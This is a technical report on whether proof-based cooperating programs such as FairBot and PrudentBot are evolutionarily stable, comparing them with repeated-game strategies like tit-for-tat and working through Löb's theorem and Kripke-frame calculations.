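# Evolutionary stability of cooperation among agents that condition on proofs about each other

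## The game, the programs and the tests of stability

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players in which each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Game theorists have used it since the early 1950s as a model of how cooperation fails. If the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code, a program can cooperate only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. Two such programs can reach mutual cooperation in a single encounter. Whether they would also spread through a population of other programs, and remain common once they had spread, is a question for evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies become more or less common according to what they earn.

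One way to build the game is from gifts, as in *The Calculus of Selfishness* (Sigmund, 2010). Each player decides whether to pay 1 so that the other receives 3. If both give, each gains 2. If only one gives, the giver loses 1 and the other gains 3. The table shows what "you" earn.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 2 | S = −1 |
| You defect | T = 3 | P = 0 |

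R, S, T and P stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment, and any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the opponent cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the opponent defects, defecting earns 0 and cooperating loses 1. Defecting is better by exactly 1 in both cases, so you can choose it without guessing what the opponent will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation.

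That argument assumes that the opponent's move stays the same when yours changes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, makes this assumption explicit by saying that defection is dominant if the players are opaque to each other. Some writers have tried to justify cooperation even between opaque players. Howard (1988) sets out an argument that two completely rational players, each knowing everything about the situation, are like two good students doing the same sum. They must get the same answer, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. The argument remains controversial. Its weakness is that resemblance doesn't give either player any influence over what the other does. Players gain that influence when they can read each other's programs.

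### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players collect the payoffs from the table. Every program has to halt against every other, which rules out, for instance, a pair that simulate each other forever. Preston McAfee studied this setting in a 1984 technical report, Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in a 1998 book. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the name "program equilibrium" and starts from the old observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare.

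A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would earn more by being the only one to switch to a different program. It is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of moves. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe these as equilibria between the agents' designers, and their examples include companies that read each other's bylaws.

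Most of what follows uses five programs. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, whatever the opponent's code. CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own. McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each proposed a version of it. When both players submit CliqueBot, each earns 2. A player who switches to any other program earns at most 0, because the opponent's CliqueBot then defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, contrary to the classical result.

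Two CliqueBots defect against each other if their source code differs by even a single space. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, expect that in a world of such programs, different cliques would defect against each other. They offer two alternatives that respond to what the opponent does rather than how its code is written. FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. PrudentBot cooperates if and only if it finds that proof and another that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second requirement, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3.

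Two FairBots cooperate with each other even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. FairBot also cooperates with PrudentBot. A real program can find only proofs up to some maximum length, called its proof budget. FairBot with a finite budget is called the bounded FairBot, or in some papers DUPOC or DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It also cooperates with its copies if its budget is large enough.

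A program is exploitable if it cooperates with some opponent that defects against it. Of the five programs, only CooperateBot is exploitable, assuming for FairBot and PrudentBot that the proof system proves nothing false. The next table gives the payoff to the program in each row against the program in each column. The outcomes follow from the definitions and from the theorems of Barasz and colleagues, and the payoffs were calculated for this report.

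| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Two DefectBots are still a program equilibrium, since nothing earns more than 0 against DefectBot. The program game therefore adds cooperative equilibria but keeps mutual defection, and the equilibrium concept alone gives no reason to expect one over the other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every equilibrium in fixed moves of the original game reappears in the program game, with programs that ignore their input. They then study a population to find out which equilibrium comes about.

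### Selection in a population

Imagine a very large population of programs that meet in random pairs and play once per meeting. Programs that earn more than average become more common. The usual way to write this down is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − φ)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that runs program i, and dxᵢ/dt is the speed at which that share changes. The term fᵢ is program i's average payoff against a randomly drawn opponent, which is the sum of the entries in row i of the table, each multiplied by the share of the program in that column. The term φ is the mean payoff of the whole population, which is the average of all the fᵢ weighted by the shares. If program i earns more than the mean, the bracket is positive and the program's share grows. The factor xᵢ in front makes this growth proportional to its current share, so a program with share zero stays at zero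 however well it would do. As Sigmund stresses, selection alone produces nothing new. New programs have to enter by mutation or by somebody's experiment.

In a population of 80% CooperateBot and 20% DefectBot, CooperateBot earns 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4 and DefectBot earns 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4. The mean payoff is 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 1.6. CooperateBot's share therefore changes at the rate 0.8 × (1.4 − 1.6) = −0.16, and after 0.1 units of time it has fallen from 80% to about 78.4% (own calculations).

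With these payoffs, DefectBot earns exactly 1 more than CooperateBot whatever the mixture, so CooperateBot's decline never reverses. Its share drops below 1% after about six units of time. The mean payoff is twice CooperateBot's share, so it falls from 1.6 towards 0, even though each step of selection favours the program that earns more.

### Four tests

Write u(a, b) for what program a earns against program b. Let nearly everyone in the population run the resident program s, and let a small fraction ε run a mutant m. The resident does better than the mutant when

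(1 − ε) u(s, s) + ε u(s, m) > (1 − ε) u(m, s) + ε u(m, m).

When ε is tiny, nearly every opponent is a resident, so u(s, s) and u(m, s) determine whether residents or mutants earn more. If the two are equal, the result depends on the rare meetings with mutants. The four standard tests differ in how they treat that tie.

| Test | Requirement for every mutant m other than s |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | u(s, s) ≥ u(m, s) |
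| Strict equilibrium | u(s, s) > u(m, s) |
| Evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) | u(s, s) > u(m, s); or a tie there, and u(s, m) > u(m, m) |
| Neutrally stable strategy | u(s, s) > u(m, s); or a tie there, and u(s, m) ≥ u(m, m) |

Every strict equilibrium is an ESS, every ESS is neutrally stable, and every neutrally stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium. None of the converses holds in general.

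A population of DefectBots is a Nash equilibrium, but CliqueBot can invade it. The Nash condition holds because no mutant can earn more than 0 against DefectBot, which also earns 0 against itself. CliqueBot earns 0 against DefectBot too, but two CliqueBots earn 2 each when they meet, while DefectBot earns 0 against every program. If CliqueBot makes up 1% of the population, it averages 0.02 against DefectBot's 0 (own calculation). It grows slowly at first, but its lead widens as it spreads. The Nash condition compares only payoffs against the resident, so it leaves out what mutants earn from one another, which is CliqueBot's entire advantage here. Under the replicator equation, every stable population state is a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria are unstable.

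A population of CliqueBots passes the strictest test, since any program with different code earns at most 0 against them, while they earn 2 against each other. The population excludes even an improved CliqueBot with slightly tidier code, just as it excludes DefectBot.

Against a FairBot population, CooperateBot earns 2, the same as the residents. The tie-break is also equal, because FairBot earns 2 from CooperateBot and CooperateBot earns 2 from its own kind. FairBot therefore fails the ESS test, though against this mutant it just meets the condition for neutral stability. Some ties of this sort are harmless. For example, a FairBot with an extra comment in its code behaves just like the original, given enough proof budget, so it doesn't matter which is more common. CooperateBot, however, matches FairBot only while no defectors are present.

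Under the replicator equation, which describes an infinitely large population without chance, the ratio between two programs stays constant while they earn equal payoffs. In a finite population, chance changes the programs' shares even when payoffs are equal, which is called neutral drift.

### Meeting again and being matched again

Two different settings involve playing the Prisoner's Dilemma many times. In one, the repeated game, the same two players meet in every round and can react to earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is a strategy for this game. The prospect of later rounds gives the players a reason to cooperate. If both know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Howard notes that every Nash equilibrium of the game with a fixed number of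 rounds has both players defecting throughout, while an uncertain ending can support cooperation.

When a population plays the program game, each program moves only once per match, so there are no earlier or later rounds to consider. A program that defects against FairBot loses FairBot's cooperation in the same match, because FairBot examines its code before moving. Programs remember nothing when new pairs form, so past results affect later matches only through the shares of the different types in the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry distinguishes between using a present move to reward or punish earlier play and having higher earners in a population "reproduce" faster. Both can happen together if a population plays repeated games.

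Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a one-shot program that resembles tit-for-tat. With a small probability it cooperates unconditionally, and otherwise it runs the opponent's program against its own code and copies the result. The collection by Duclaux and colleagues includes a TitForTatBot, whose matches also last one move. Theorems about tit-for-tat in the repeated game don't apply directly to either program.

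### Three views

On one view, selection favours proof-based cooperators. They earn 2 each when they meet one another, and defectors gain nothing by exploiting them, so they should spread at the defectors' expense. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, with eight programs and the payoffs used here, every randomly drawn starting population reached full cooperation under the replicator equation.

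The same simulations also allow a more pessimistic view, in which proof-based cooperation is lost through drift. In most runs, the bounded FairBot ended up coexisting with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, and all three earned 2 regardless of their shares of the population. Because their payoffs are equal, selection no longer keeps FairBot common. If CooperateBot replaces enough of the FairBots by chance, DefectBot can enter a population that would earlier have kept it out. This is an indirect invasion, in which the spread of a neutral mutant allows a harmful one to enter.

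Both of these arguments depend on the assumption that a program's share grows according to its payoff. The remaining view is that the outcome depends on whether agents change in this way. Sigmund derives the replicator equation from reproduction, and also from one kind of imitation, in which a player copies a neighbour with a higher payoff with a probability proportional to the difference. But agents may also repeat what has worked for them, or copy whatever is most common regardless of payoff. They may also try strategies that nobody around them is using, which can bring back a program that selection alone would have removed for good.

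## Cooperation in populations that play the repeated game without reading each other

In the repeated game, players can make their cooperation conditional without reading each other's code. Since around 1980, biologists and economists have studied how this kind of cooperation evolves, and their results are the natural benchmark for proof-based programs. Reading source code has an evolutionary advantage over a strategy like tit-for-tat only if it makes a population of defectors easier to invade or makes the resulting cooperation last longer.

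Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability w, the continuation probability. With w = 0.9, a match lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds on average. The table shows each row strategy's expected total payoff over a match (own calculations). Always-cooperate and always-defect are the repeated-game counterparts of CooperateBot and DefectBot.

| | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat |
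|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Always-defect | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | −1 | 20 |

Against a defector, tit-for-tat loses 1 in the first round and defects from then on, so the match ends at −1 for tit-for-tat and 3 for the defector.

### How much tit-for-tat it takes to displace defectors

Let a share x of the population play tit-for-tat while everyone else always defects. Tit-for-tat averages 20x − (1 − x) = 21x − 1, and always-defect averages 3x. Tit-for-tat therefore grows when x is above 1/18, or about 5.6%. Below that share it dies out, because its players meet each other too rarely to make up for what they lose to defectors.

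For other continuation probabilities w, tit-for-tat's threshold is (1 − w)/(2w) (own calculation). It is 50% at w = 0.5 and about 0.5% at w = 0.99. At w = 1/3 it reaches 100%, so tit-for-tat can't gain on defectors in matches that short. FairBot has no such threshold because it loses nothing to DefectBot.

A lone tit-for-tat mutant in a large population is far below the 5.6% threshold. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), published after tit-for-tat had won Axelrod's computer tournaments, Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton suggested that reciprocity could start among relatives or in clusters, where tit-for-tat players meet each other more often than they would by chance. With the totals above, a small cluster grows if more than 1 in 21 of its members' matches are with each other, however rare tit-for-tat is in the whole population (own calculation). Once tit-for-tat is common, a defector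 earns 3 per match, while the residents earn 20. Axelrod and Hamilton concluded that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable if the players are likely enough to meet again.

### Why no pure strategy is an ESS

That conclusion doesn't hold under the definition of an ESS used here, which requires residents to earn strictly more than any rare mutant. In a population of tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes, nobody defects, so nobody retaliates. A mutant that always cooperates would never retaliate, but it earns the same 20 as the residents.

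Every pure strategy (one that doesn't randomise) fails the test for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) in the repeated game. When it plays against itself, it produces one fixed sequence of moves. A mutant can follow that sequence exactly and differ only in what it would do after some other sequence. Residents and mutants then behave identically towards each other and earn identical payoffs, which is enough to fail the test.

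In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) consider mutants in pairs to answer the objection that a mutant that behaves just like the residents does no harm. For tit-for-tat, the pair is tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

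Tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats always cooperate with each other and with their own kind, so they earn 20 in these matches. They differ when they meet suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round. Tit-for-tat punishes that defection and suspicious tit-for-tat copies the punishment, so the two take turns exploiting each other for the rest of the match. This gives tit-for-tat an expected total of about 8.9. Tit-for-two-tats overlooks the first defection, and both players cooperate from the second round on, which gives it 17 (own calculations). Once there are a few suspicious players in the population, tit-for-two-tats earns more than tit-for-tat and spreads.

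Suspicious tit-for-tat earns only about 11.1 against tit-for-tat, so at first it survives only if mutation keeps supplying it. But it earns 21 against tit-for-two-tats. Once tit-for-two-tats makes up about 90% of the population, suspicious tit-for-tat can also grow by selection (own calculation).

A similar pair exists for any pure strategy s if w is above 1/3. The following construction is this report's own. A "probe" opens with the move that s doesn't open with. In the second round, s responds to the probe with a fixed move, and a "near-copy" of s plays the opposite move. From the third round on, the probe cooperates with anyone who played that opposite move and defects against everyone else. The near-copy gets at most 1 less than s in the second round, then 2 per round where s gets at most 0. At w = 0.9, the near-copy therefore scores at least 15.3 more than s per match with a probe. Between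 themselves, s and the near-copy are still tied.

This argument assumes that players make no mistakes, that matches are long enough, and that mutation keeps producing the probe. It also assumes that both mutants are among the strategies that can arise, so it does not apply to a model that allows only tit-for-tat and always-defect.

Part of the disagreement with Axelrod is about definitions. He tested whether a single mutant could earn more against the residents than the residents earn against each other. This is the Nash condition, and tit-for-tat passes it whenever w is at least 1/3. Neutral stability is stricter than the Nash condition but weaker than evolutionary stability. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak with showing in 1995 that the repeated game has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies.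 No strategy is evolutionarily stable, but far too many are neutrally stable, which raises the question of how long a neutrally stable strategy would last.

### Indirect invasion

Cooperation may not last long. In a mixture of tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, both strategies earn 20, so their shares drift. If always-cooperate has a share y, a rare defector earns 30y + 3(1 − y), which exceeds 20 when y is above 17/27, or about 63% (own calculation). Above that share, defectors can invade, which they could not do in a pure tit-for-tat population. Whether they then take over depends on how much tit-for-tat is left, since an unconditional cooperator loses 10 in each meeting with a defector and a tit-for-tat player loses only 1.

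The same thing can happen to defectors. Suspicious tit-for-tat never cooperates first, so in a population of defectors it behaves exactly like them and can spread by drift. García and van Veelen pair it with a mutant that cooperates unconditionally in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent. Against a defector, this mutant loses 1.9. Against suspicious tit-for-tat, it loses 1 in the first round, but both players cooperate from the second round on, so it earns 17 overall. The mutant can invade once suspicious players make up about 10% of the population (own calculations with w = 0.9).

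*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that when the continuation probability is high enough, every equilibrium of the repeated game, cooperative or not, can be invaded indirectly. A neutral mutant can drift into the population and give another mutant a selective advantage.

They ran simulations to measure how often populations take such a path, since the proof shows only that one exists. Each player was a finite automaton, a small machine with a list of states, a move for each state and rules for changing state after the opponent's move. Mutation could add a state, delete one, change a move or change a rule, so any automaton, of any size, could eventually arise. The runs shown in the 2018 article used the payoffs of this report with 1 added to each, matches of four rounds on average, a mutation probability of 1 in 10,000 and populations of 512 and 1,024.

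To separate real transitions from the mutants that constantly appeared and died out, they counted only the most common strategies that together made up 90% of the population. They also wrote an algorithm that computes the best response to any given automaton, which let them check whether a common strategy was a Nash equilibrium. In large populations, nearly all the pure strategies that became common were Nash equilibria, but the populations still kept moving between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the moves out of equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

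Earlier simulations could look more encouraging because they were short. As García and van Veelen recount, in David Fogel's 1993 simulations cooperation emerged from a population of defectors, but the runs lasted at most 1,000 generations, too few to check whether it would also collapse. Kristian Lindgren ran his 1991 simulations for up to 90,000 generations and found cycles.

A small cost for complicated strategies breaks the ties in favour of the simplest strategies. Van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, find that with such costs, always-defect is the only strategy that is evolutionarily stable with a uniform invasion barrier, meaning a single minimum share of the population that any mutant would have to exceed to invade. If the costs are small enough, indirect invasions still occur through mutants that are almost neutral.

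### How long each stage of the cycle lasts

If cooperation always collapses and always comes back, it is useful to measure how much of the time a population cooperates. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied this in a finite population with three strategies: always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. They subtracted a small amount from tit-for-tat's payoff because it is more complex. Always-cooperate then does slightly better than tit-for-tat in a population of tit-for-tat players, and always-defect does much better than always-cooperate in a population of always-cooperate players. Always-defect is the only strict equilibrium, so under the replicator equation a population near it would stay there.

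Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) found that the population cycles from always-defect to tit-for-tat to always-cooperate and back to always-defect. The time average of this cycle can be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat, even though tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium when playing it carries a cost.

The time a population spends at each stage depends on how long a successful mutant takes to appear. Suppose there are 100 players, with the match totals from the first table, no cost on tit-for-tat, and mutations so rare that each mutant has died out or taken over before the next one appears. At each step a random player looks at another and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1d)), where d is how much more the other player earns on average. A single defector takes over a population of unconditional cooperators with a probability of about 64%. A single tit-for-tat player takes over a population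 of defectors with a probability of 4.7%, since chance can carry it over the low threshold. A single unconditional cooperator takes over a tit-for-tat population with a probability of only 1%, because it has no advantage and can spread only by drift. Since this is the least likely of the three takeovers, the population spends the most time at tit-for-tat.

The next table shows the resulting long-run shares of time for different population sizes (own calculations).

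| Population size | Tit-for-tat | Always-defect | Always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| 100 | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | under 1% |
| 10,000 | about 0% | about 100% | about 0% |

Drift slows as the population grows, since a neutral mutant takes over a population of N with probability 1/N. But the chance that tit-for-tat gets over its threshold falls exponentially, which is eventually much faster, so very large populations keep defecting. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, study a game with a fixed number of rounds under a class of imitation rules. They similarly find that cooperative behaviour prevails most of the time if the population is neither too small nor too large.

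A payoff deduction for playing tit-for-tat raises the threshold the strategy must cross and gives always-cooperate an advantage over it. In the population of 100, a deduction of 0.1 per match, half a percent of what two cooperators earn, lowers tit-for-tat's share of the time from 82% to 72% (own calculation).

The well-known result that finite populations can favour tit-for-tat is correct, but it holds only when the population size is in the right range, playing tit-for-tat reduces fitness very little, and players rarely make mistakes.

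### Mistakes

All the neutral mutants above depend on some sequences of moves never occurring. If players sometimes make the wrong move by accident, every sequence occurs occasionally, so a mutant that responds differently to one of them no longer earns exactly the same payoff as the rest of the population. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

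Always-defect satisfies this condition, but tit-for-tat doesn't. If your tit-for-tat opponent defects by accident, retaliating starts a long stretch of alternating defections worth about 11.1 to you at w = 0.9, whereas cooperating restores mutual cooperation and is worth 20 (own calculations, ignoring further mistakes). In an infinitely repeated game with rare mistakes, two tit-for-tat players spend equal time in all four outcomes and average (2 − 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1 per round, half what they would earn without mistakes.

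A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift handles accidents better. It repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 2 and switches if it earned 0 or −1. After an accidental defection, the player who earned 3 defects again and the player who earned −1 switches to defection. Both then earn 0, both switch, and cooperation resumes. Once an accident leads win-stay, lose-shift to defect against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 3 and keeps defecting. Always-cooperate therefore earns less than the residents and can't drift into the population, much as CooperateBot does badly against PrudentBot. The weakness of win-stay, lose-shift is that it cooperates with a defector every other round.

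*Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) compares these strategies in large populations with rare mistakes, rare mutations and infinitely repeated matches. When only tit-for-tat and always-defect are available, the population spends all its time at tit-for-tat. When always-cooperate is added, the population spends all its time at always-defect instead. Mistakes give always-cooperate an advantage in a tit-for-tat population, so the probability that it takes over doesn't shrink as the population grows, while the probability that tit-for-tat replaces defectors shrinks exponentially.

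Adding win-stay, lose-shift reverses the outcome again if the benefit of cooperation is more than twice its cost. In the game used here, the benefit is three times the cost. At that ratio, win-stay, lose-shift has a share of 100.00% in the paper's numerical results for a population of 10,000. At a ratio of exactly two, always-defect has 92% and win-stay, lose-shift has 6%. Tit-for-tat never wins in the long run, but it is better than win-stay, lose-shift at breaking up a population of defectors, so without it win-stay, lose-shift needs a ratio of at least three to win.

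This best case for cooperation without reading code depends on how the game is played. Win-stay, lose-shift can't correct mistakes when players move in turn instead of simultaneously. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022) reports less cooperation in the alternating game, in simulations of strategies that remember only the previous round. The pattern holds for matches of at least about ten rounds. Cooperation is unlikely to evolve in shorter matches, whereas proof-based programs need only one round to cooperate.

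### Which strategies can arise

In the 2007 model of Imhof and colleagues, adding a single strategy changed which strategy won in some cases and made no difference in others. This is a reason to be wary of any result that rests on three or four hand-picked strategies, including the table of population sizes above. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) addresses this problem by proposing three principles for choosing a model's strategies. The first is that the strategies should be unbiased and computationally equivalent. The paper's opening example uses always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and always-defect.

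García and van Veelen argue that if every equilibrium in the open-ended case has a path out of it, making the strategies more sophisticated won't stop the cycles, and that this should be true of any kind of machine, including Turing machines. The average level of cooperation would depend more on which mutants tend to appear, and in what order, than on how well the players reason.

This does not settle the matter for proof-based programs, because a strategy here is a rule that takes the history of moves and returns the next move. Such a rule treats two opponents who have made the same moves so far identically, even if they would act differently later. The near-copy in the argument against pure strategies can invade because the resident can't respond to a difference that hasn't yet shown up in play. A program that reads its opponent's code can in principle respond before the first move. CliqueBot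 does so by refusing to cooperate with any code but its own, and it is a strict equilibrium, which no pure strategy in the error-free repeated game can be. FairBot can also read its opponent's code, but it treats CooperateBot as it treats its own copies, so CooperateBot is a neutral mutant among FairBots, like the one that undermines tit-for-tat.

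## How a program that searches for proofs decides whether to cooperate

Two FairBots cooperate even though each first needs a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, which concerns what a system of axioms can prove about its own proofs.

### Löb's theorem

A proof is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Barasz and colleagues take their axioms from Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard theory of the whole numbers. PA also covers source code and proofs, because you can encode any text as a number. "X cooperates with Y" becomes a statement about numbers, and so does "PA has a proof that X cooperates with Y".

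The notation □A means "PA has a proof of A", and PA ⊢ A means that PA really does prove A. The box can appear inside a proof, so PA can prove things about what PA proves.

Most people would accept that if PA proves A, then A is true. In symbols this is □A → A. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, describes when PA itself can prove such a statement:

If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if A has a proof, then A is true" (□A → A) only when it can also prove A. Suppose A is "0 = 1". Since A is false, □A → A means that 0 = 1 has no proof, or equivalently, that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, it could also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove that it is. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it is why PrudentBot needs a second, stronger set of axioms.

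Proving □A → A is no easier than proving A when A is an open conjecture in mathematics, but if A is a statement about a program, the programmer can make □A → A true by writing it into the code.

### Two FairBots

Let A be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate if A has a proof, and PA can verify this from the code, so PA ⊢ □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A. Both programs therefore find a proof of A and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

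The argument also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The two codes give □B → A and □A → B.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves A and it proves B.
3. By steps 1 and 2, □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

FairBot doesn't compare its source code with its opponent's, so one FairBot can be written in Python and the other in C++. They can even use different axioms, as long as both proof systems include a common core that is sufficient for the argument.

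Many people wrongly expect two FairBots to defect against each other. They reason that the first must prove what the second will do, which depends on what the second proves about the first, and so on until both searches run out and both programs defect. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

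FairBot searches through finite texts instead of running its opponent, so it avoids the regress that would occur if each program ran the other. One of those texts proves A without following either search to its end. The proof of Löb's theorem shows how, using a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then A". Logicians can construct L with the same trick that lets a program contain its own source code.

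1. Suppose that L has a proof. Then PA also proves "if L has a proof, then A", which is equivalent to L.
2. PA can check the supposed proof of L, so it also proves "L has a proof".
3. Together these give a proof of A. So if L has a proof, A has a proof.
4. FairBot cooperates if A has a proof. So if L has a proof, A is true.
5. Step 4 is equivalent to L itself, so the argument up to here is a proof of L.
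6. Since L has a proof, step 4 gives A.

All six steps can be carried out in PA. The argument involves a hypothetical proof once, in step 1, and never a proof about a proof about a proof.

Two FairBots cooperate, although mutual defection would also be consistent with their rule if neither found a proof. Barasz and colleagues attribute this to an asymmetry in the rule, which requires a proof to cooperate but not to defect. CupodBot, one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study, swaps the two actions by defecting if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and cooperating otherwise. By the same argument, two CupodBots defect against each other. Löb's theorem therefore leads to whichever action requires the proof, which need not be cooperation.

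### Why defectors cannot exploit FairBot

FairBot cooperates with a program only after finding a proof that the program cooperates with it. If the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

FairBot needs sound axioms to avoid being exploited, although it can cooperate with its copies without them. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot whose axioms are those of PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with a FairBot that uses correct axioms. But it also cooperates with an opponent that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1, which in reality always defects. The faulty axioms imply that PA proves 0 = 1, so the faulty FairBot finds a proof that this opponent cooperates, and loses 1 (own derivation).

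### Working out a match in stages

Finding a separate proof for every pair of programs would be slow, but there is a shortcut for programs whose action depends only on what can be proved about how the opponent behaves towards the program itself or towards simpler programs. Barasz and colleagues call these modal agents. CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. CliqueBot isn't, because it distinguishes between programs that behave identically but have different code.

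Write X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y", FB, PB and DB for FairBot, PrudentBot and DefectBot, and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The two proof-based programs are then:

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) and □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

The second half of PrudentBot's formula requires a proof in PA that, if PA is consistent, X defects against DefectBot. This is equivalent to requiring a proof in PA+1 that X defects against DefectBot, where PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

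One can work out a match by evaluating these formulas at stages 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each stage, □A counts as true if A was true at every earlier stage. Every claim about the opponent is inside a box, so the values at each stage depend only on earlier stages. After finitely many stages the values stop changing, and the final value is what the program does. Logicians call such a chain of stages a finite Kripke frame.

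At stage 0 there are no earlier stages, so every □A is true, including □⊥. Stage 0 therefore represents the case in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. PA can't rule this case out, by Gödel's theorem, so it can't prove any claim that fails at stage 0. PA+1 does rule it out, so PrudentBot's second test ignores stage 0.

Barasz and colleagues only sketch the method, though two of them wrote a computer program that checks their results. The stages below are this report's own calculations. C means cooperate and D means defect.

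| Program and opponent | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot with DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot with DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot with CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot with FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot with PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot with itself | C | C | C | C | C |

Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at stage 0, where everything counts as provable. It defects at every stage from 1 on because DefectBot defected at stage 0.

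Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first test always succeeds. The second test requires CooperateBot to have defected against DefectBot at every earlier stage except stage 0. At stages 0 and 1 there are no such stages to check, so PrudentBot cooperates. From stage 2 on, the second test includes stage 1, where CooperateBot cooperated with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects.

FairBot passes PrudentBot's second test because it defects against DefectBot from stage 1 onwards. Only the first test remains, and it is the same as FairBot's own rule, so the two programs cooperate at every stage. PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot from stage 1 onwards, so it passes its own second test and cooperates with its copies.

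If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, the second test would include stage 0. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at stage 0, so the modified PrudentBot would defect against FairBot, and for the same reason against itself. In terms of proofs, FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent.

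A comment under the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that fails even the test in PA+1. It cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Like FairBot, it cooperates with itself and no opponent can exploit it. But it cooperates with DefectBot at stages 0 and 1, and PrudentBot ignores only stage 0, so the two defect against each other. A PrudentBot that ran its second test in PA+2, which also assumes that PA+1 is consistent, would ignore stage 1 as well and cooperate (own calculations). Barasz and colleagues note that stronger axioms in this test let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs, with no loss of safety.

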